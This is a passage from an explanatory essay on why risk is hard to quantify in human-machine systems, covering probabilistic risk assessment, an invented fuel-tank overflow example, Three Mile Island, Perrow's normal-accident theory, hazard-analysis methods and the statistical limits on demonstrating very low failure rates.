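# Why risk is hard to quantify in human-machine systems when one failure can cause unforeseen others

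## What is being estimated when a risk is quantified?

Quantitative risk assessment is the practice of estimating how often things will go wrong in an activity and how much harm will follow when they do. Nuclear regulators, space agencies and fuel depot operators use the results to decide whether a system is safe enough to run and which safeguards are worth paying for. Most of the systems they assess are human-machine systems, in which people and machines together produce the outcome, such as a pilot and an autopilot or a reactor and its control-room crew.

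Human-machine systems are hard to assess because the machine reacts to a fault, people react to the machine, and either reaction can cause harm that nobody listed beforehand. A risk estimate that omits this harm can be wrong by a large factor even if every number in it is correct.

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a fuel tank filled almost to its brim. An initiating failure is the first departure from intended behaviour, say a valve that does not close. A scenario is one whole chain of events from an initiating failure to an outcome. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, describes scenarios as conjunctions of technical failures, human actions and external events, so people belong in the chain from the start. Two numbers go with each scenario. Its frequency is how often analysts expect it per year, per flight or per hour of operation, and its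 impact is the size of the harm if it happens. (Not everyone uses these words. Fyffe (2026), comparing the vocabulary of US nuclear bodies, lists "event sequence", "accident sequence" and "hazard scenario" for roughly the same thing.)

### Risk as a list

The definition that textbooks still teach comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. Before defining risk, they separate it from hazard. The ocean is a hazard whoever crosses it; the risk is great in a rowboat and small in a liner, because the liner is a safeguard. To say how great or how small, an analyst has to answer three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? What are the consequences if it happens? One answer to all three is a triplet (s, p, x): a scenario, its probability and its damage. The risk is the complete set of them:

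R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

Many people use a shorter definition, in which risk is probability times consequence. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* sets the two side by side and gives the units of the short one: a probability per year times a loss in euros comes out in euros per year. With several scenarios, the analyst adds up the products:

expected loss = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p_N x_N

Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading to reduce risk to expected loss. An accident that kills one person every year and an accident that kills a thousand people once in a thousand years have the same expected loss, but hardly anyone would call them the same risk. They wrote that "a single number is not a big enough concept" and preferred a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the chance of suffering at least that much. Paté-Cornell adds that the average is useful to a decision maker who cares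 about average losses but insufficient for one who puts more weight on the extremes.

They are right about this, but the sum and the curve share a limitation that matters more here. Analysts compute both from the same list of scenarios, and a scenario missing from the list adds zero to either. Kaplan and Garrick saw the problem and proposed an extra category for everything the analysts had not thought of, though its probability is hard to estimate.

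### A tank that overflows

Probabilistic risk assessment, or PRA, is the standard method for building the list and attaching the numbers. An invented example shows how it works.

A pipeline fills a fuel tank. A level controller closes the inlet when the fuel reaches a set height, using a level sensor that also feeds the display in front of the operator. If the controller fails and the fuel keeps rising, a separate high-level switch sets off an automatic shutdown. If the shutdown fails as well, the operator should notice and stop the flow by hand. Long experience has given the site three good numbers:

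- The controller fails 0.1 times a year, or about once a decade.
- The shutdown fails in 1 of 100 demands.
- The operator fails to act in 1 of 10 cases where the shutdown has failed.

An event tree works forward from the initiating failure. The analyst begins with "controller fails", asks in turn whether each safeguard works, and draws a branch for each answer. Multiplying the frequency of the initiating failure by the probabilities along a branch gives that branch's frequency.

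| Path after the controller fails | Calculation | Frequency per year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown works | 0.1 × 0.99 | 0.099 | No overflow |
| Shutdown fails, operator acts | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.9 | 0.0009 | No overflow |
| Shutdown fails, operator does not act | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 0.0001 | Overflow |

The three frequencies add up to 0.1 a year, the frequency of controller failure, because every failure leads to one of the three outcomes. The calculated overflow frequency is 0.0001 a year, or once in 10,000 years.

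A fault tree works in the opposite direction, from an unwanted event back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. For example, the shutdown does not stop the flow if either the high-level switch sticks (say 4 times in 1,000 demands) or the shutdown valve jams (6 in 1,000). Because one failure is enough, the analyst joins them with an OR and adds the probabilities as a close approximation, which gives the 1 in 100 in the table. Where several failures must all occur, the analyst joins them with an AND and multiplies. The branching stops at parts for which failure data exist.

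Analysts combine the two diagrams in practice. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, uses a parachute jump as an example in its glossary of risk terms. The event tree covers whether the main chute works and, if it does not, whether the reserve does. A fault tree then traces "reserve chute fails" to causes such as a broken rip cord, an automatic activation device that does not fire and, further down, a dead battery. In the glossary, both diagrams can also include human errors, with each human action treated as either succeeding or failing.

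This multiplication uses a rule that Paté-Cornell states for any two events: the probability of both is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. So the 1 in 100 must be the probability that the shutdown fails *when the controller has just failed*. If the two share a part, that probability may be higher than the shutdown's failure rate in routine tests.

To calculate expected loss from frequency, the analyst also needs the impact of each outcome. Suppose nine overflows in ten stay inside the wall around the tank and cost £200,000 to clean up, while the tenth catches fire and costs £50 million. The spills contribute 0.00009 × £200,000, or £18 a year. The fires contribute 0.00001 × £50 million, or £500 a year. The expected loss is £518 a year, nearly all of it from a fire that the analysts expect once in 100,000 years. A reader can't tell that from the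 total alone, which is roughly Kaplan and Garrick's complaint.

### The missing row

We can now add one secondary behaviour, meaning undesirable behaviour that an earlier failure sets off. Some of the controller's failures happen because its sensor sticks at a normal reading, so the controller keeps filling the tank. The high-level switch works and the shutdown trips, but the operator sees a normal reading on the display, takes the shutdown for a false alarm, and overrides it. Fuel flows again and the tank overflows.

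If this happens in 5% of controller failures, it adds 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 overflows a year, fifty times the calculated figure. The true total is then 0.0051 a year, or about once in 200 years. If the impacts stay the same, the expected loss is about £26,000 a year rather than £518.

Yet an auditor checking the inputs would find no errors. The controller fails 0.1 times a year. The shutdown tripped as it should when the fuel rose. The operator's 1 in 10 applies to cases where the shutdown has failed, and here it had worked. The mistake is in the first row of the table, where the analyst wrote "no overflow" against a frequency of 0.099. That row combines about 0.094 failures a year that end safely with 0.005 that do not. The analyst had included the operator in the tree as the last safeguard and never asked whether the same person could undo the shutdown.

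The omission also distorts decisions. If the site buys a shutdown system ten times as reliable, the calculated frequency falls by 90%, but the true frequency falls by less than 2%, from 0.0051 to 0.00501. A clearer display, or a rule against overriding a shutdown without a second check of the level, might remove most of the risk, but the calculation would show no benefit from either.

The missing behaviour can matter even if it is much rarer than 5%. The listed safeguards let through only one controller failure in a thousand, so an unlisted behaviour that gets past them once in a thousand failures doubles the overflow frequency. If the listed safeguards were better, an even rarer behaviour would have the same effect.

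The example is invented, but it resembles real calculations. After the explosion at the Buncefield fuel terminal in England in 2005, operators of similar sites sent the British safety regulator their own estimates of overfill risk. They used layers of protection analysis, a simplified form of event tree analysis that multiplies the frequency of an initiating failure by the failure probability of each safeguard. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009) examined 15 of these analyses in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*. The analysts had often put the failure rate of the tank gauge at about 0.1 a year without supporting evidence. They had usually set the probability that an operator would fail to respond to an alarm at 0.1, a value they took from an industry standard and did not justify for the site. Often the same level device appeared to serve more than one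 layer of protection. One company counted the failure of its gauging system as a cause of overfilling, but also counted that system's alarms as a safeguard against overfilling.

The finding most relevant to the missing row is that none of the 15 analyses described how its authors had searched for initiating failures, so Chambers and colleagues could not tell whether the lists were complete. A regulator reading the same documents would have had no way to check for a missing row either. Chambers and colleagues reviewed paperwork without separate knowledge of the sites, and their results are evidence about how people do these calculations rather than about how often tanks overflow.

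### Uncertain, underappreciated and unknown

People say "we don't know the risk" about three rather different situations, and the tank can illustrate each.

In the mildest case, the scenario is on the list but its frequency is uncertain. The site may have had its controller for only a few years, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.3 failures a year. Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for the measurable result of many repeated trials and "probability" for a state of knowledge. An analyst can then assign probabilities to the possible frequencies and carry them through the calculation, which produces a family of curves, each with a stated confidence. Paté-Cornell similarly distinguishes aleatory uncertainty, the randomness in throwing a die known to be fair, from epistemic uncertainty, not knowing whether the die is fair.

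This is good practice, but even a wide error band around the listed scenarios does not account for the missing row. If all three of the tank's listed numbers were too low by a factor of three, the overflow frequency would be 0.3 × 0.03 × 0.3 = 0.0027 a year, still only about half of what the override adds.

An underappreciated risk is one that people knew about but judged far too small. In the tank example, an engineer suggests that an operator might use the override, a colleague replies that no trained operator would, and the team either assigns the scenario a probability of one in a million or leaves it out. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, put both Space Shuttle disasters in this class. Hot gas leaking past an O-ring seal destroyed *Challenger*, and a piece of insulating foam punctured the wing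 of *Columbia*. Before either accident, engineers knew that O-rings could fail in the cold and that foam from the external tank could damage the orbiter. Benjamin and colleagues blame the misjudgement largely on overconfidence after earlier successes and on weak validation, including a model of foam damage that nobody had tested adequately across the full range of flight conditions. Unlike in cases of ordinary uncertainty, the people involved were confident in their estimate, so any uncertainty range they put around it would have been narrow and too low.

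A risk estimate can also miss a scenario that nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick describe a Los Angeles man whose enemies put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. If anyone had asked him whether it was risky to reach inside, he would have said of course not. His estimate was reasonable given what he knew, and more data on his past trips to the mailbox would only have made him more confident.

A scenario may be missing from an analysis because someone dismissed it or because nobody imagined it. The finished analysis looks the same in both cases, and only the minutes of the meeting, if anyone kept them, would show which happened. The two cases need different remedies. Evidence about a dismissed scenario often exists already, and somebody has to reopen the argument. If nobody imagined the scenario, the analysts need a way to find it or allow for it.

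Even after an accident, it can be unclear how to classify the risk. Benjamin and colleagues count the Fukushima meltdowns of 2011 as a known risk that materialised, but note that others would call it underappreciated. They add that with only one core-melt accident of that type on record, nobody can show that it was anything other than an extremely rare event that happened to occur.

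## How does one failure set off behaviour that the analysis did not list?

The tank overflow combined a shared sensor with a mistaken operator, and real accidents often combine several steps like these. Looking at them separately still helps, because a method that finds shared sensors well may be poor at finding mistaken operators.

### Routes from a failure to an unlisted behaviour

Two safeguards that look independent on a diagram may run on the same power supply or read the same sensor, so that one fault disables both. Machines can also affect each other because they are close together. In 1980 Texaco was drilling for oil from a rig on Lake Peigneur in Louisiana, above Diamond Crystal's salt mine. The drill broke into the mine and the lake drained into it. According to the encyclopedia entry *Normal Accidents*, the lake emptied in seven hours and nobody died. The people running the rig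 and the mine had not understood how their operations were connected, and afterwards each company blamed the other. An analyst studying only the rig could have listed every way the drill might break without including a flooded mine.

A safeguard that works as designed can also cause trouble if it receives a wrong signal. Driverless haul trucks in surface mines stop when their sensors detect an obstacle. *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, a study of Australian mining by Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues, notes that too much water sprayed on a haul road could form pools that trigger the sensors and stop a truck. After a stop, according to the study, a controller who cannot see the road asks someone in the field whether it is clear, then overrides the stop. The truck travels some distance before its obstacle detection works fully again, so a false alarm can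 leave it moving with weaker protection than it had before. If several trucks have stopped, the controller may also release the wrong one.

Repeated failures can change people's habits even if each failure is harmless. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) analyse an invented airport where an AI tool recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. The example came from an incident in December 2023, when a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it declared a fuel emergency.

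Larwood and colleagues draw the controller and the tool as two loops of observing, assessing the situation, deciding and acting. They mark every point where information passes from one loop to the other, and at each point they go through a list of general ways to fail. For example, when the controller looks at the recommended sequence displayed by the tool, the sequence may keep changing, make no sense to the controller, or take too long to understand.

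A single failure of this kind does little harm, because the controller can fall back on their own plan. If it keeps occurring, Larwood and colleagues argue, the controller may stop reading the recommendations (disuse) or accept them without understanding them (misuse). A controller who ignores the tool loses its help when the workload is too high and the recommendation is right, while one who follows it blindly no longer catches its mistakes. An event tree that gives the controller a fixed probability of checking the tool would miss both effects, because the real probability depends on how the tool has behaved over the previous weeks. The example shows how such habits could form, but it contains no data on how often they do.

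Participants in the mining study described much the same thing at a coal processing plant. An alarm goes off ten times without consequence, so the operator acknowledges it and carries on. The operator may keep ignoring the alarm even after someone repairs the equipment, when the alarm could be real.

### Three Mile Island

A person may also misread a failure and respond to a problem that the system does not have. This happened at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979.

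The accident began at about 4 a.m. with failures in the non-nuclear part of the plant. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure rose in the circuit that carries coolant through the reactor, and a relief valve opened to lower it. The valve was on top of the pressurizer, a tank of water and steam that keeps the pressure in the circuit steady. The valve should have closed once the pressure had fallen far enough, but it stuck open. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the control room instruments indicated that it was closed.

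A light on the panel showed only that the electric power that opened the valve had gone off, but the operators assumed that the valve had shut. According to TMIA's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, an account from a local watchdog group, the valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, the circuit lost about 32,000 gallons of coolant, more than a third of its capacity.

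The operators had no instrument that showed how much water covered the reactor core. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, they judged it from the water level in the pressurizer, which was high. That inference is reasonable in normal operation, but coolant was now leaving through the top of the pressurizer, and steam forming elsewhere in the circuit pushed water towards it, so the level could stay high while the core was running short of water.

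Emergency pumps started automatically and forced water into the circuit at high pressure. To the operators, the circuit appeared to be overfilling. Their training had taught them not to fill the pressurizer completely, because without a cushion of steam they would lose control of the pressure, so they throttled the pumps. The core overheated, and about half of it melted. TMIA reports that the accident would have been minor if the operators had closed a backup valve or just left the pumps on.

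If an analyst had drawn an event tree before this accident, one row would have read "relief valve sticks open, emergency cooling starts, core stays covered". The first two entries came true, but the third did not. To foresee that, the analyst would have needed another branch, in which the operators turn down a working safeguard. To see why competent people would do that, the analyst would have had to consider a valve, an indicator light and a level gauge together. The row for the tank was wrong at the same point.

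### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), and at greater length in a 1984 book, that some systems will produce accidents of this kind however well people run them. He had written a paper on the plant's organisation for the presidential commission that investigated the accident. He attributed the accident to two properties of the system, which he called interactive complexity and tight coupling, rather than to the operators.

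A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect each other in unplanned or hidden ways. In such a system, no single operator can immediately foresee what an action will do, according to *Normal Accidents*, a summary on the US patient-safety website AHRQ PSNet. A tightly coupled system has little slack. Once a process has begun, it has to finish within a certain time, so a disturbance spreads before anyone can step in.

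A system can be complex or tightly coupled without being both. In his encyclopedia article *Normal Accidents*, Perrow gives a dam as an example of tight coupling, because nobody can isolate a failed component before others fail too. A university is complex but loosely coupled. Someone else can take an absent teacher's class, and there is usually time to reverse a dean's bad decision. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled, which is why Perrow worried about them.

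His argument is roughly as follows. Parts fail all the time, mostly without consequence. Occasionally, several small failures coincide in a combination that nobody has examined, and there are too many combinations to examine them all. A system with 1,000 parts contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. In most of these groups the parts never interact, but nobody can tell which ones do without examining them. When a bad combination occurs, tight coupling leaves the operators no time to work out what is happening. Eventually, one of these combinations will get past the safeguards.

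Adding safeguards may not help, because each one brings new parts and connections. At Chernobyl, for example, tests of a new safety system helped produce the meltdown, according to Princeton University Press's description of *Normal Accidents*.

Perrow calls these accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they are common. An inevitable accident might take ten years to happen, or a million. His argument therefore gives a reason to expect unlisted scenarios, but no way to calculate their frequency, which a risk estimate needs.

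High-reliability researchers disagree with him about what follows. They studied organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which run hazardous technology with few serious accidents. They attribute this record to staff who train constantly, check each other's actions and report small errors before those errors can combine. On this view, the operator who might undo a safeguard is also the person best placed to notice something unforeseen.

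Perrow doubted that an organisation could make its operators reliable in this way, because his two properties call for opposite kinds of management. According to one *Book Review* of his work, operators must be free to act at once on their own judgement when interactions are unpredictable, but they need central control when the system is tightly coupled, because what one operator does changes another's task. High-reliability researchers answer that the organisations they studied combine the two, by following a strict hierarchy in routine work and deferring to whoever knows most when the pace increases.

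It is hard to settle this disagreement by looking at safety records, because the same record can fit both views. High-reliability researchers count air traffic control as a success for their side. Perrow says that better organisation and technology made it less complex and less tightly coupled, so his theory would also predict its good record.

Neither complexity nor coupling has an agreed scale. If analysts can always decide afterwards that a system with few accidents was less complex than it looked, no safety record could count against the theory. Interactions are also hard to count. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a critical reading that applies his terms to aviation, points out that the interface between two parts can itself count as a part, so the number of parts and interactions depends on how the analyst draws the diagram. The patient-safety definition has a similar problem. What an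 operator can foresee depends on the operator's experience, so under that definition a plant could become less complex by hiring better staff.

*Beyond Normal Accidents*, which proposes a systems approach to safety, credits Perrow with recognising the difficulties but calls him "unnecessarily pessimistic" about dealing with them. Three Mile Island gives this criticism some support. A light that showed the valve's position, or a gauge for the water over the core, could have stopped the sequence of failures, and neither required unusual engineering. Perrow's defenders can reply that such remedies are easiest to see after an accident, and that the next accident will need a different one.

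Perrow seems to be right on the narrower point that a list of scenarios cannot be complete, because there are more combinations than anyone can check. This would be true even if accidents were not inevitable and complexity could not be measured on a scale. But a better search could still find many of the important combinations, and several methods exist for conducting one.

### Why common search methods miss secondary behaviour

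Failure modes and effects analysis starts from a list of parts. For each part, analysts write down what it does, how it can fail, what might cause the failure and what would follow. A version called FMECA also ranks the failures by severity. In the tank example, an analyst might write that the level sensor sticks at a normal reading, the controller overfills the tank, and the high-level switch stops the flow. That entry is correct, but the form has no obvious place for the operator's mistaken belief about the shutdown, because that belief is not a failure of the sensor or the switch.

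The method works even less well when nothing breaks. Kaloudi and Li's *Comparison of risk analysis approaches for analyzing emergent misbehavior in autonomous systems* mentions the Millennium Footbridge in London, which closed because its designers had not anticipated the sideways forces that pedestrians would produce. No component was faulty, but when the bridge swayed slightly, people naturally adjusted their steps to keep their balance, which made it sway more.

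Kaloudi and Li then compared four methods, using a hypothetical swarm of drones that receives false sensor data. They concluded that the failure-modes method covered incidents in single components but not the interactions between them, while a variant of STPA, the method described below, covered both. Neither method could deal with uncertainty, because both use qualitative descriptions. Kaloudi and Li based these judgements on the literature, not on a trial with working analysts.

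In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team goes through a design section by section and applies guidewords such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to quantities such as flow, pressure and level. "More level" would lead the team to consider an overfilled tank almost at once, but it would not prompt them to consider that an operator might override the shutdown, so someone on the team has to think of that.

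The five guidewords of SHARD, an adaptation of HAZOP for computer-based systems, are omission, commission, early, late and value. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) similarly says that the quality of the analysis depends on how creatively the analysts apply them. Guidewords also do not stop a team from dismissing a scenario it has thought of.

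System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, begins with control instead of parts. Analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, which commands they can give and what feedback they receive. For each command, the analysts ask whether harm could follow if the controller:

- does not give it when it is needed;
- gives it incorrectly;
- gives it too early or too late;
- gives it in the wrong order or for the wrong length of time.

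Analysts using STPA then look for reasons why a controller might give an unsafe command, including a false belief about the state of the system. A command can be unsafe even if no part has failed. In the tank example, the command "override the shutdown" is dangerous when the tank is full, and someone might well give it if the display is stuck at a normal reading. The procedure therefore leads an analyst to the missing row, provided that the override is on the diagram. If the diagram shows the shutdown as an automatic device with no human control over it, an analyst using STPA can miss the row too.

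Stefanakos and colleagues used SHARD and STPA together on MammoBot, a prototype two-armed robot that supports patients with weak upper bodies during breast X-rays, when radiation prevents staff from holding them. Many of the hazards they identified came from bad timing, premature actions and people misreading the robot's state, without any component failing. This is good evidence that these methods can find such hazards, but weaker evidence about which hazards matter most in use, because STPA directs analysts towards such problems and the prototype has no accident record to compare with the list.

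STPA also does not estimate how often the events it identifies will occur. An analyst who finds that an operator might override the shutdown still has to judge how likely that is.

### Four methods tried on the same cases

Hassall and colleagues tested some of these methods in three one-day workshops in 2021, each with eight or nine participants from the mining industry. The cases were driverless haul trucks at a surface mine, automated coal cutting underground and a remotely controlled coal processing plant. In each workshop, the group applied four methods in the same order, spending about 75 minutes on each.

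They began with HAZID, a guided discussion of unwanted events, their causes and their consequences, and then used FMECA. The third method was SAfER (strategies analysis for enhancing resilience), in which participants consider how people might decide what to do, for instance by following the procedure, guessing, copying others or putting the task off. They finished with STPA.

Hassall and colleagues report that each method "identified similar information". They did not count what each method missed, but their results tables show some differences. In the table below, the examples in the middle column come from all three cases, while the gaps in the right column come from comparing the four analyses of the haul trucks.

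| Method | Examples of what participants found | What they did not record for the haul trucks |
|---|---|---|
| HAZID | A driverless truck dumps coal into a bin while people work underneath, because it does not need the plant's permission | Any problem with loading bays, the spots where an operator tells trucks to park for loading |
| FMECA | Lost communications halt automated coal cutting, so people return to the coal face to work among the dust and machinery | An operator creating a loading bay at the wrong time (they did record a missing bay and a misplaced one) |
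| SAfER | Operators ignore an alarm after ten harmless ones; drivers trust old wheel tracks although a truck can change its path | Mechanical causes such as a failed parking brake |
| STPA | An operator creates a new loading bay too early, and the truck in the current bay moves to it | Vehicles entering the driverless area without authorisation |

Several of these are secondary behaviours in the sense used here. When communications fail, for example, the automation stops safely, and the harm comes from sending people back to a place that the automation had allowed them to leave. The loading bay case is different because the truck obeys a valid command and no part has failed. FMECA participants looked at the same task and thought of a bay that nobody creates and a bay in the wrong place. The problem came up in STPA, under the form's column for timing.

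The analyses also differed in how they treated alarms. HAZID participants listed "operators ignoring alarms" as a cause of collisions between vehicles, and FMECA participants blamed missed alarms on overload and poor displays. Only the SAfER analysis recorded that operators ignore an alarm because earlier ones had been harmless. A better display would do little to prevent this, because the operators have already learned to disregard the alarm.

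With another day, participants might have filled many of the gaps using the same forms, so the gaps are not evidence of fixed weaknesses in the methods. Each group had just over an hour per method, and no workshop completed the SAfER analysis. The STPA analysis of the haul trucks covered only a few commands.

Participants also rated the methods from 1 to 5. For identifying threats, SAfER scored 4.25, STPA 4.13, HAZID 4.0 and FMECA 3.71. HAZID scored highest for judging the size of the impact, at 3.89. (The study's abstract reverses this, naming HAZID as best for threats and SAfER as best for impact.) Only seven to nine people answered each question, which is too few to rank the methods. They all came from the underground and processing-plant workshops, because the researchers did not collect the final survey for the haul trucks. The ratings also reflect how useful each method felt to participants,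 who could not know what it had missed. Hassall and colleagues recommend combining methods, which seems sensible given the differences in the table.

The fixed order makes the comparison harder to interpret. The same people used all four methods on the same day, so anyone who had thought of a hazard during HAZID could list it again under STPA, which may explain some of the similarity between the results. If separate teams had worked without contact and produced nearly the same list, that would have been some evidence that few hazards remained to be found, but the evidence is much weaker when one group produces similar lists a few hours apart.

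The researchers also had no independent list of hazards to check the results against. The cases were hypothetical and generalised, so there were no later accidents to compare with the tables, and nobody had planted hazards in the descriptions to see who would find them. The study can show that one method led participants to a hazard they had not recorded with another, but it gives no way to estimate how many hazards they missed with all four.

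## Why is it hard to say how often a hazard will occur?

Once analysts have listed a hazard, they estimate its frequency by counting events and dividing by exposure. The result depends on which events they count and how they measure exposure. If they count the operator's override, the tank in the earlier example overflows about once in 200 years. That is the same as one chance in 1.7 million in any given hour, and a company with 200 such tanks should expect about one overflow a year.

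### The choice of event

In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) show that the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but does not specify which event the probability refers to. The choice of event affects what companies have to do, because in several sensitive areas a provider can avoid the duties for high-risk systems by judging that its own system poses no significant risk.

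For example, a hypothetical chat service might have 300,000 users who each have 100 conversations a year, with one conversation in 10 million causing serious harm.

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| A given conversation causes harm | 1 in 10 million |
| A given user suffers harm during a year | 1 in 100,000 |
| At least one user suffers harm during a year | 95% |

The last figure is so high because 30 million conversations a year produce three harmful ones on average, so the chance of having none is e⁻³, or about 5%. A provider could truthfully report the first row, though a regulator may care more about the third. Gasiola and colleagues call picking the interpretation that gives the most convenient answer "risk hacking", and they recommend that regulators ask for estimates under several.

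The 95% also depends on the assumption that harmful conversations occur independently. Suppose instead that all the harm comes from a faulty update, which the provider releases once a century and which hurts 300 people before anyone withdraws it. The average is still three harms a year, or one per 10 million conversations, but the chance of any harm in a given year is now 1%. The average rate doesn't show this difference, just as expected loss didn't in Kaplan and Garrick's example. Secondary behaviour can produce rare disasters of this kind, because a single initiating failure may lead to many harms.

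### What a clean record can show

Many of the hazards that people worry about most have never happened, so there are no occurrences to count. As Gasiola and colleagues point out, a frequentist, who equates probability with observed frequency, may then put the probability at zero. A Bayesian, who starts from a prior judgement and updates it with data, will put it above zero. The frequentist approach gives a provider that assesses its own system an incentive to collect very little data, because if it observes no harm, it can report no risk.

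Calculating an upper bound removes that incentive. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 30 clean trials the bound is about 10%, and after 3,000 it is 0.1%, so a provider with less data gets a higher bound. The bound means only that, if the true probability were higher, a record this clean would turn up less than one time in twenty, so it is not a best guess of that probability.

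The same rule applies to hours of operation. Aviation engineers often aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence, they would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. They could finish in about 340 years by running 1,000 copies at once, if the copies were identical and the test reproduced real flight conditions. If one failure occurred during the test, they would need about 4.7 billion hours in total.

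In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli used this kind of argument to conclude that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of software on which lives depend. One of the two workarounds they rejected is to use a reliability growth model, which tracks how failures become rarer as programmers fix faults and then extrapolates. According to Butler and Finelli, such models still require an excessive amount of testing.

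The other is to have separate teams write several versions of the program, so that if one version fails, another can take over. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But both teams might misread the same sentence of the specification. If even 1% of one version's failures coincide with a failure of the other, both will fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often. Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence at such low failure rates. An experiment would have to count joint failures, which would take billions of hours of testing.

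Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini used a Bayesian argument to reach a similar conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Someone who starts with almost no idea of the failure rate, and then watches the system run for T hours without failing, should put the chance of it running another t hours without failing at T/(T + t). When t equals T, that chance is one half, so a program that has just run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of getting through the next 1,000.

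A Bayesian can do better by starting with prior evidence, such as the record of similar systems or the quality of the development process. For targets as low as one failure in a billion hours, though, nearly all the confidence has to come from this evidence rather than from the test. In a simple version of the calculation, the prior counts as a number of imaginary failure-free hours, which the analyst adds to the real ones. To reach one failure in a billion hours after a test of 10,000 hours, the analyst must begin with 999,990,000 imaginary hours.

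Ladkin (2005) advises engineers to give up claims of ultra-low failure rates that they cannot demonstrate. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more hopeful about quantification. He argues that it is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case. He worries that standards will therefore leave it out, and that engineers who merely follow a standard will miss chances to reduce risk. These positions are compatible because the difficulty of demonstrating a failure rate depends largely on how low the rate must be. If a protection system may fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, the rule requires 30,000 test demands without a failure, which an automated test rig may be able to run.

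Engineers can also use a system's design to argue that failures will be rare. Suppose that a complex controller has a backup so simple that reviewers can hope to prove it free of faults. Tests support a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 demands for the controller, and the reviewers put the chance that the backup contains any fault at 1 in 1,000. The chance that both fail on a given demand is then at most 1 in 10 million. Multiplying the two probabilities is easier to defend here than for two ordinary programs, because whether the backup contains a fault doesn't depend on which demand arrives. It still requires the reviewers' doubts about the backup to be independent of their doubts about the controller. The 1 in 1,000 figure is also a judgement about the quality of a proof, so testing can't confirm it.

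Such a proof seems a good reply to Butler and Finelli when the system is small and the specification is right. It does not help much with secondary behaviour, because it covers what the backup does, not what people do to it. At Three Mile Island, the emergency pumps started as designed, but the operators then throttled them.

### Why there is less data on what follows a failure

In the 3/n rule, n includes only the trials in which the behaviour could have occurred. Secondary behaviour has few such trials because an earlier failure has to trigger it. The tank's controller fails about once in ten years, and the operator overrides the shutdown after 5% of those failures. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one override, a company would have to observe about 60 controller failures, which would take 600 tank-years, or 30 years with 20 tanks. To show that overrides follow fewer than 1 in 1,000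 controller failures, it would need 3,000 failures without an override, or 30,000 tank-years.

Ordinary operation can leave such behaviour hidden for a long time, as an early fault in the Space Shuttle's software shows. *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) draws on Orr's own experience of checking that software. In September 1981, between the first and second flights, a crew was using a simulator to practise an emergency landing in Spain after losing all three main engines when the main flight computers locked up. The software had begun a routine after the second engine failed, and when the third failed about a second later, it restarted the routine without resetting it. The backup computer took over, so the simulated flight survived.

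The first Shuttle mission had flown with this error on board. The faulty sequence could run only if a second and a third engine failed between 0.91 and 1.42 seconds apart. A thousand normal flights would not have revealed the error, so it would have been a mistake to count them as evidence about emergencies.

Benjamin and colleagues note that testing subsystems separately tends not to reveal accidents that arise from complex interactions between them. Tests of the whole vehicle in realistic conditions could reveal these accidents, but running enough of them to demonstrate a low probability usually costs too much.

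The system also changes while the data accumulate. Over the 30 years that the tank company needs to collect enough data, it will probably replace sensors, redesign displays and hire new operators. Many of these changes will improve the site, but the data collected before them will no longer describe the site as it is.

Repairs make this difficulty worse. Suppose a program runs for a million hours, fails once, and is fixed. If the engineers keep counting the million hours, they assume that the fix introduced no new fault, but if they start again from zero, they discard evidence about the code they did not touch. The 3/n rule does not help them decide how much of the old record still applies.

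Orr describes a case in which a record of successful flights was no evidence against a hazard. By the summer of 1984 the Shuttle had flown 11 times. Programmers had made many small changes to its software since the first flight, and together these had created a timing error. If two pieces of the program happened to run in the same cycle, the computers would send the "arm" and "fire" commands at the wrong interval to the device that separates the boosters and the external tank. Orr puts the chance of this happening on the twelfth flight at 1 in 6, though none of the first 11 flights had been exposed to the error. Engineers first believed that the hardware would still work. A hurried test showed that it would not, and NASA held the launch for two days while programmers supplied a fix.

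People change too, usually without leaving a record. When an operator stops believing an alarm, nobody writes it in the maintenance log the way they would if the alarm were replaced.

### Estimates of the Space Shuttle's risk
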